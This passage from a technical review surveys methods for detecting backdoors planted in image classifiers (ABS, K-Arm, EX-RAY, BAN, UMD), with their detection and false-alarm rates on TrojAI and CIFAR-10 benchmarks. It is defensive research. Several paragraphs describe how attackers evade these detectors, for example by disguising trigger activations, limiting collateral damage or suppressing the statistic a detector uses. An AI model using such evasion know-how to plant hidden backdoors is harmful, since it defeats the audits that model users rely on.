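ABS instead tests individual neurons inside the network. Liu, Lee and colleagues reason that a planted trigger gives at least one neuron an unusually strong influence on the output for the target class. ABS runs an image through the network, then varies one neuron's value while holding the others in its layer fixed. In their illustration, raising a neuron from its normal value of 20 to about 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, whatever the image shows.

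Some harmless neurons, such as those that represent wheels, also raise a class's output. To filter them out, ABS takes each neuron's smallest increase over all the available images, since a planted trigger should work on every image. It then ranks neurons by how much more they raise their strongest class than their second strongest, because a harmless feature often belongs to several classes.

For each of the ten best candidate neurons, ABS searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the critical value while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. This should be hard for a harmless neuron, which normally responds together with others. ABS then measures how often the pattern changes the network's output, and flags the model if this rate is an outlier compared with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

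ABS recovered triggers with success rates between 77 and 100 per cent on 177 backdoored models. On 144 clean models, the highest rate was 80 per cent, due to the antlers. Among CIFAR-10 models, the lowest rate for a backdoored model was 90 per cent, so a cut-off between 80 and 90 would have separated the two groups. But ABS had only one image for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the difference between 80 and 90 per cent is a single image.

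The gap did not last on TrojAI's second round, which had triggers of up to 900 pixels. ABS detected 254 of 276 models with polygon-shaped triggers but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean models, or 39 per cent. Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the same clean models, or 60 per cent. Stimulating single neurons therefore seems to help, but a clean model can also have a neuron dedicated to a strong natural feature.

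### Checks against the differences between classes

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, use symmetry to tell planted backdoors from classes that naturally look alike. If a small change turns class A into class B because the two look alike, a small change should also turn B into A, whereas a planted backdoor normally works in only one direction.

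Their detector, K-Arm, treats each class and each pair of classes as one option in a game of chance and spends most of its search time on the options that look promising. For a pair of classes, it searches in both directions. Late in the search, its measure of suspicion comes down roughly to

size of the trigger from B to A ÷ size of the trigger from A to B

If the two sizes are 60 and 50, the ratio is 1.2 and the classes are probably just similar, but if they are 400 and 50, the ratio is 8 and the pair from A to B is suspicious. K-Arm concentrates on such pairs, then compares the smallest trigger with a fixed size limit, which was 300 for all TrojAI models.

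Adding the second direction raised the share of correct verdicts in three rounds of TrojAI:

| TrojAI round | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 79% | 91% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% |

These figures combine false alarms and missed backdoors. If the check only withdrew alarms, all of the improvement came from clean models, because withdrawing an alarm from a backdoored model makes the result worse. In that case, it would have corrected at least 14 false alarms per 100 models tested in round 2.

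The check works better for natural backdoors that come from similar classes than for those that come from a strong feature of one class. An antler may turn a car into a deer, but there may be no small patch that turns a deer into a car, so this natural backdoor would look planted. Shen and colleagues apply the check only to pairs because they consider such confusion rare for triggers that work on all classes. Tao and colleagues later found natural patches that worked on most images in all 20 CIFAR-10 networks, which casts doubt on this view.

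EX-RAY compares what the trigger does inside the network with what distinguishes the two classes. It first looks for the smallest set of channels that separates source class from target class. If the network swaps the values of these channels between a source image and a target image, it must also swap its two answers. EX-RAY then repeats the search with ordinary source images and the same images with the trigger. Each search gives every channel a weight between 0 and 1, and the two lists of weights overlap by

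sum of the smaller weight for each channel ÷ smaller of the two lists' totals

Suppose a layer has five channels, and the weights that separate the classes are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the trigger's weights are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, the overlap is 1.5 ÷ 1.5, or 100 per cent. The trigger consists of ordinary class differences, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. If the trigger's weights are 1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10 per cent, which suggests a planted trigger. In a further test, EX-RAY also classifies a trigger as natural if each set of channels can replace the other. It reports the model as clean if it classifies every trigger found as natural.

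Liu, Shen and colleagues added this check to two detectors and tested them on clean models and models with polygon triggers.

| Detector and TrojAI round | Clean models flagged, without check | With check | Backdoors detected, without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 39% | 3% | 92% | 72% |
| ABS, round 3 | 41% | 9% | 93% | 79% |
| ABS, round 4 | 70% | 11% | 96% | 73% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 60% | 13% | 71% | 50% |

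This is a large reduction in false alarms, but the check also dismisses between one in seven and three in ten of the planted backdoors that the detector had found. A stricter cut-off would have a similar effect, but EX-RAY probably adds information. In round 2, the full version and a version that swapped channels in only one direction each flagged 19 clean models, but the full version detected 198 backdoors and the one-direction version detected 157.

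Adding EX-RAY to ABS is worthwhile for an auditor who rarely meets a backdoor. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, about 2 per cent of alarms from ABS alone are correct at the round 2 rates, compared with 17 per cent when EX-RAY is added. But a user who worries about any small patch that can fool the model would lose useful warnings.

The check also allows a detector to look for large triggers. In a test with reflections as triggers, ABS detected all five backdoored models but also flagged 17 of 20 clean ones. EX-RAY reduced the number of flagged clean models to three and still detected all five backdoored ones.

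EX-RAY misclassifies triggers when its assumption about class differences is wrong. In one clean model, two classes were so similar that an arbitrary speckle could change the model's prediction from one to the other. The speckle did not resemble any real difference between the classes, so EX-RAY classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, two classes differed mainly in whether they had a red or a white border. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

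An attacker can cause the second failure deliberately. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a network so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same internal activity as real images of the target class. Against the strongest version of this attack that still worked, ABS with EX-RAY could catch the backdoor only by also flagging 13 of 20 clean models. The disguise reduced the network's accuracy from 89 to 82 per cent.

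Later work has moved this comparison into the search itself. The 2025 correction by Yang, Miller and Kesidis should keep an antler from producing an extreme score. The older correction for classes that a model already confuses would not, because a network can recognise every deer and still mistake other images for deer when antlers are added to them.

### What would settle a disputed case

The user's question is easier to settle. The user stamps the recovered trigger on images that were not used in the search and counts how many change class. If the model will run on a street camera, the test should include printed triggers photographed from different angles. If the trigger works and is small enough for an attacker to use, the model has a weakness, regardless of how it was trained.

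The most direct evidence of a planted backdoor is a set of training images that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. If the training data is unavailable, the next best test is to stamp the recovered trigger on images and run them through a clean model trained on similar data. The white square planted in the digit recogniser should have almost no effect on a clean model, whereas an antler should still make a clean model classify cars as deer. UMD's check, which tries a trigger on other pairs of classes, needs no second model, but it doesn't test whether the trigger also works on a clean one.

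A trigger that works equally well on several independently trained clean models is very probably natural. Failure on clean models is weaker evidence that a trigger was planted, because some of the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found were much less effective on other architectures. An auditor should therefore test the trigger on several clean models with the same architecture as the suspect model.

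Even this test cannot resolve every case. According to Guo, Wang and colleagues, the attack behind the two Trojan face models in the Neural Cleanse experiments finds a natural backdoor and strengthens it by retraining. Such a trigger may work moderately well on clean models and almost perfectly on the suspect model. A large difference in success rates would suggest tampering, but ordinary differences in training also change how well a natural trigger works. The auditor would need the original model or the training records to prove that someone had strengthened the trigger.

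## Does a planted backdoor always stand out?

The median rule can also pass a model that contains a backdoor. It works only if the backdoor leaves most components unaffected and gives the affected one a score far from the rest. Yang and colleagues say that most detectors for finished models depend on such an extreme outlier. They expect these detectors to miss a backdoor when the attacker poisons so little of the training data that the backdoor barely changes the score but still works, or when a harmless class has such strong features that it scores as high as the target class. A backdoor with only one source class, many target classes or an unusual kind of trigger may not produce an outlier either.

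### One source class

Suppose a trigger makes a ten-class network label cats as dogs but has no effect on other images. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that also turns birds, ships and trucks into dogs, and the backdoor doesn't help with those. The trigger it finds may be nearly as large as the one it finds for a class with no backdoor, which would explain why it missed so many single-source backdoors in the 2020 comparison.

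A detector that scores pairs of classes avoids this problem, because the cat–dog pair has a small trigger of its own. A detector with one score per class has to rely on collateral damage, the tendency of a single-source trigger to work on other classes too. Xiang and colleagues measured this in ten CIFAR-10 models with one backdoored pair each. The trigger worked on more than 80 per cent of images for several other pairs with the same target class. But attackers can limit collateral damage. Yang and colleagues tested an attack that confines the trigger more closely to its source classes and describe it as substantially harder to detect.

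### Many target classes

In an all-to-all attack, one trigger makes the network assign each source class to a different target class, for example each digit to the next one up. Every class is then a target, so the outlier test has no clean majority to compare against.

Berta and colleagues planted a backdoor in all ten classes, and the table shows how this affected SODA's outlier test. It gives Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

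| CIFAR-10 models | One class attacked | All ten classes attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Trained to resist small input changes | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Only the second row is informative, because SODA had already failed on the ordinary models when there was a single target. On the resistant models, its correct verdicts fell from 23 out of 28 to 17, which is too close to the 14 expected from guessing to count as detection. The comparison with reference models, which doesn't need a clean majority within the suspect model, made no mistakes on either group with four of the five sets of images tried.

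Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use a different test or cut-off for all-to-all attacks. Yu and colleagues explain that such an attack leaves anomalies in the final-layer weights of every class, so DFBScanner relies on its comparison with clean models. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes HTell, which sends random probes through a network's final layers and normally looks for one class whose response peaks. An all-to-all attack may produce no single peak, so HTell has a separate variant that measures similarity. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a detector for networks that compute with brief pulses. It checks only the most suspicious class, and the researchers used ten clean and ten backdoored models to set a separate cut-off for all-to-all attacks. All three detectors need more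 than the suspect model to handle these attacks.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) judges each candidate trigger by its own success rate instead of comparing classes. In a test against an attack that plants many triggers for different targets, the extra targets made detection easier because finding any one trigger was enough. The drawback is that a natural backdoor can also have a high success rate.

Scoring pairs of classes can restore the clean majority. In an all-to-all attack on K classes, each source class has one target, so the backdoor affects K of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs:

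share of pairs affected = K ÷ (K × (K − 1)) = 1 ÷ (K − 1)

With ten classes, that is 11 per cent of the pairs, and with 43 it is 2 per cent. With three it is half, so the network needs at least four classes. Pair scores do not help if the attacker plants a separate trigger for every class and each trigger works on all images, because every pair then has a small trigger. This was the case in the Neural Cleanse experiment with 43 targeted traffic signs.

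### Triggers that change features

Reese and colleagues note in the TrojAI report that trigger inversion relies on the trigger being consistent and small in the network's internal features. They estimate that more than half of the programme's datasets suited the method. Trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger resembles a harmless pattern.

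Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *BAN* (2024), tested how much the kind of trigger matters. For each of three architectures, they used 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 models backdoored with each of five triggers. Two triggers simply add something to the image, either a patch of 3 by 3 pixels or random noise blended over the picture. The other three are a slight warping, a trigger that differs from image to image, and a reduction in the number of colours. Each percentage in the table combines the three architectures and covers 60 models.

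| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models flagged) | 0% | 17% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| Small patch | 93% | 77% | 82% | 88% | 98% |
| Blended noise | 98% | 80% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Warping | 57% | 78% | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| Different for each image | 0% | 62% | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| Fewer colours | 15% | 55% | 67% | 83% | 97% |

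Neural Cleanse found nearly all the simple triggers but none of the 60 backdoors whose trigger differs from image to image. It searches for one small pattern that works on every image, and these backdoors do not have one. TABOR, which also searches for a pattern of pixels, had similar results. Neural Cleanse flagged no clean model in this test, so a lower cut-off might have caught some of the backdoors it missed. In other researchers' tests, however, it flagged between 16 and 43 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 models.

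FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF are later inversion methods that don't limit the search to pixels. FeatureRE, for example, searches for a trigger among the network's internal activations. These methods did much better than Neural Cleanse on the last three triggers but worse on the small patch, and they flagged more clean models as backdoored.

Xu and colleagues explain that a patch leaves weaker traces in the features than the newer triggers do. They split the features before the final layer into those the network needs for correct answers and the rest, then classified clean images using only the rest. The network's error was 0.26 with the patch and 0.20 with the blended noise, so the remaining features still led mostly to correct answers. With the other three triggers, the error was between 2.2 and 2.8. Methods designed to capture strong backdoor features can overlook the weak ones of a patch.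 A backdoor that stands out in pixels may therefore be hard to spot in features, or the reverse.

BAN, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, makes a backdoor more conspicuous before looking for it. It first disturbs the network by changing each neuron's weights slightly:

disturbed weight = (1 + δ) × weight

It keeps every δ below a small limit and chooses the values that cause the most errors on clean images. In a clean network, these errors spread over many classes, but in a backdoored one they tend to lead to the target class. BAN then looks for a mask over the features that minimises

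error with the masked features − error with the remaining features + λ × size of the mask

Finally, it passes clean images through the disturbed network using only the remaining features. If the wrong answers are concentrated in one class, it flags the model.

The penalty on the mask's size is essential. The original version of BTI-DBF lacked it, so for the patch trigger the mask grew to 8,054 out of 8,192 and left almost nothing in the remainder. With the penalty added, the method detected 18 of 20 ResNet-18 models for the patch, up from 5, and all 20 for the blended noise, up from 0.

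The most difficult attack in these experiments used a single source class and a trigger that differs from image to image. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and Unicorn detected none of 20 such models, while BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF detected all of them. For all-to-all attacks, Xu and colleagues propose checking the answers for each class separately, but in their experiments with these attacks they measured how well BAN repairs a model, not how often it detects the backdoor.

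### The price of a lower cut-off

A user worried about missed backdoors can lower the cut-off or score pairs of classes, but both lead to more false alarms. The table shows the share of clean ten-class models that a one-sided rule would flag if the scores were independent and normally distributed with a known centre and spread.

| Cut-off | 10 class scores | 90 pair scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 11% |
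| 2 | 21% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 99.8% |

A cut-off of 2 misses a target class with an index of 1.7. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 catches it but also flags half of all clean models. Scoring pairs instead of classes also increases false alarms unless the user raises the cut-off. It therefore helps only if the backdoor stands out much more clearly among pairs than among classes.

### How UMD finds a group of suspicious pairs

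UMD, the 2023 detector by Xiang and colleagues, scores class pairs so that it can find backdoors with several targets. Some harmless pairs also have small triggers, so UMD tests a group of related pairs instead of single ones.

After inverting a trigger for every pair, UMD measures the transferability from each pair to each other pair:

transferability from pair A to pair B = share of images from B's source class that A's trigger sends to B's target class

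Suppose a backdoor makes a network classify cats as dogs and ships as trucks. The trigger recovered for the cat-dog pair should be close to the planted one, so stamping it on ships should make the network classify most of them as trucks. If this happens for 90 per cent of the ships, the transferability from the cat-dog pair to the ship-truck pair is 0.9. There is no reason to expect a natural trigger that makes the network classify cats as dogs to also make it classify ships as trucks. Xiang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect attack and perfect trigger inversion, the transferability from one backdoored pair to another is at least as high as to a harmless pair.

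UMD then selects the group with the highest value of

lowest average transferability between a member and the other members − highest average transferability from the members to an outside pair

The first term keeps harmless pairs out of the group, and the second keeps the group from being too small. Suppose four backdoored pairs have a transferability of 0.9 to one another and all other transferabilities are 0.1. A group of these four pairs scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the group leaves out one of the four, that outside pair has an average of 0.9, so the score falls to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If the group contains all four and a harmless pair, the harmless pair has an average of only 0.1, so the score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

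Checking every possible group would take too long, so UMD starts with the two pairs with the highest transferability and repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest score. It never puts two pairs with the same source class in a group, because one trigger cannot send the same images to two targets. It then chooses the best group size and repeats the search from five starting points.

The selection always produces a group, even in a clean model, so UMD still has to test whether the group's triggers are unusually small. It calculates

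anomaly index = (median of the group − median of the other pairs) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD of the other pairs)

where the scores are reciprocals of the trigger sizes. Leaving the group out of the MAD means that the backdoored pairs cannot mask themselves by inflating the spread. Using the group's median protects against a single natural backdoor. Suppose the other pairs have a median of 0.8 and a MAD of 0.1, and a clean model's group has scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 3.0. The highest score alone would have an index of 14.8, but the group's median of 0.9 gives an index of only 0.7.

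### UMD against the older detectors

The main CIFAR-10 test used 10 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each type of attack. Half of the backdoored models had a faint cross over the whole image as the trigger, and the other half had a small patch. The table shows the share of models that each detector flagged.

| CIFAR-10 models | Neural Cleanse | Class-pair detector from 2020 | K-Arm | UMD |
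|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 30% | Set in advance | 10% |
| One target for all source classes | 55% | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two source classes, each with a target | 20% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Five source classes, each with a target | 20% | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight source classes, each with a target | 30% | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Every class a source and a target | 30% | 45% | 45% | 95% |
| Average over the attacks | 31% | 41% | 74% | 91% |

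In tests of attacks with several targets, Neural Cleanse flagged 25 per cent of the backdoored models and 40 per cent of the clean ones, so its alarms were not evidence of this kind of backdoor. UMD raised the average detection rate from 31 to 91 per cent, with fewer false alarms.

K-Arm, which compares the smallest trigger with a fixed size limit, came second. Xiang and colleagues used the test results to choose a limit that kept the overall false alarm rate at 5 per cent. A real user could not choose the limit this way. Even with this limit, K-Arm detected fewer than half of the backdoors when every class was a target.

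UMD also identifies the affected class pairs. In the CIFAR-10 models that it correctly flagged, it found an average of 88 to 100 per cent of these pairs, depending on the attack. The average fell to 65 per cent on Imagenette when every class was a target. Checking a CIFAR-10 model takes about 0.3 hours, but checking a traffic-sign model, whose 43 classes form 1,806 pairs, takes 2.5 hours.

The choice of cut-off matters much less for UMD than for the simpler rules. At a nominal false alarm rate of 40 per cent (a cut-off of about 2.5), UMD detected 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10 backdoors and flagged three clean models. At 0.1 per cent (a cut-off of about 4.2), it detected 89 per cent and flagged one. Most of the groups it selects in backdoored models evidently lie far beyond both cut-offs. The cut-off mattered more on Imagenette, where lowering the nominal rate from 5 to 0.1 per cent removed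 both false alarms but reduced detection from 85 to 75 per cent.

### What the group contributes

Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with the plain MAD rule, applied to all 90 pairs, and with a modified MAD rule. The modified rule keeps a flagged pair only if its highest mutual transferability with any other pair is in the top ten. They ran all three methods on ten clean CIFAR-10 models and on 40 models with several targets and the faint cross as the trigger.

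| Version | Clean models flagged, nominal rate 5% | Clean models flagged, nominal rate 0.1% | Backdoored models detected, nominal rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD rule on all pairs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 |
| With a transferability check | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 40 of 40 |
| Full UMD | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 38 of 40 |

The plain rule flagged every model, clean or not, so its perfect detection rate is worthless. The backdoored pairs may still have stood out, since Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an even higher cut-off might separate the two kinds of model well. But a user who has only the suspect model cannot know where to set that cut-off. Grouping the pairs largely solves this problem, though it missed two backdoors.

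UMD still flagged one or two clean models in ten on each dataset, although a single test with a cut-off of 3.2 would flag fewer than one in a thousand if the scores were normally distributed. This is probably because the group is not a random sample of harmless pairs. A natural trigger such as an antler can make a model classify images from several classes as deer, so those pairs have small triggers that also transfer to one another. Xiang and colleagues warn that triggers inverted from many images often pick up such class features, and they recommend using fewer images if too many pairs appear related.

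UMD is also weaker when only one pair is backdoored, because it looks for a group of pairs. It still detected eight of ten such models, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the additional pairs that collateral damage creates. An attack that avoids collateral damage would probably be harder for UMD to detect. An attacker who knows which statistic a detector uses can also suppress that statistic, as Khilar found in tests published in November 2026.
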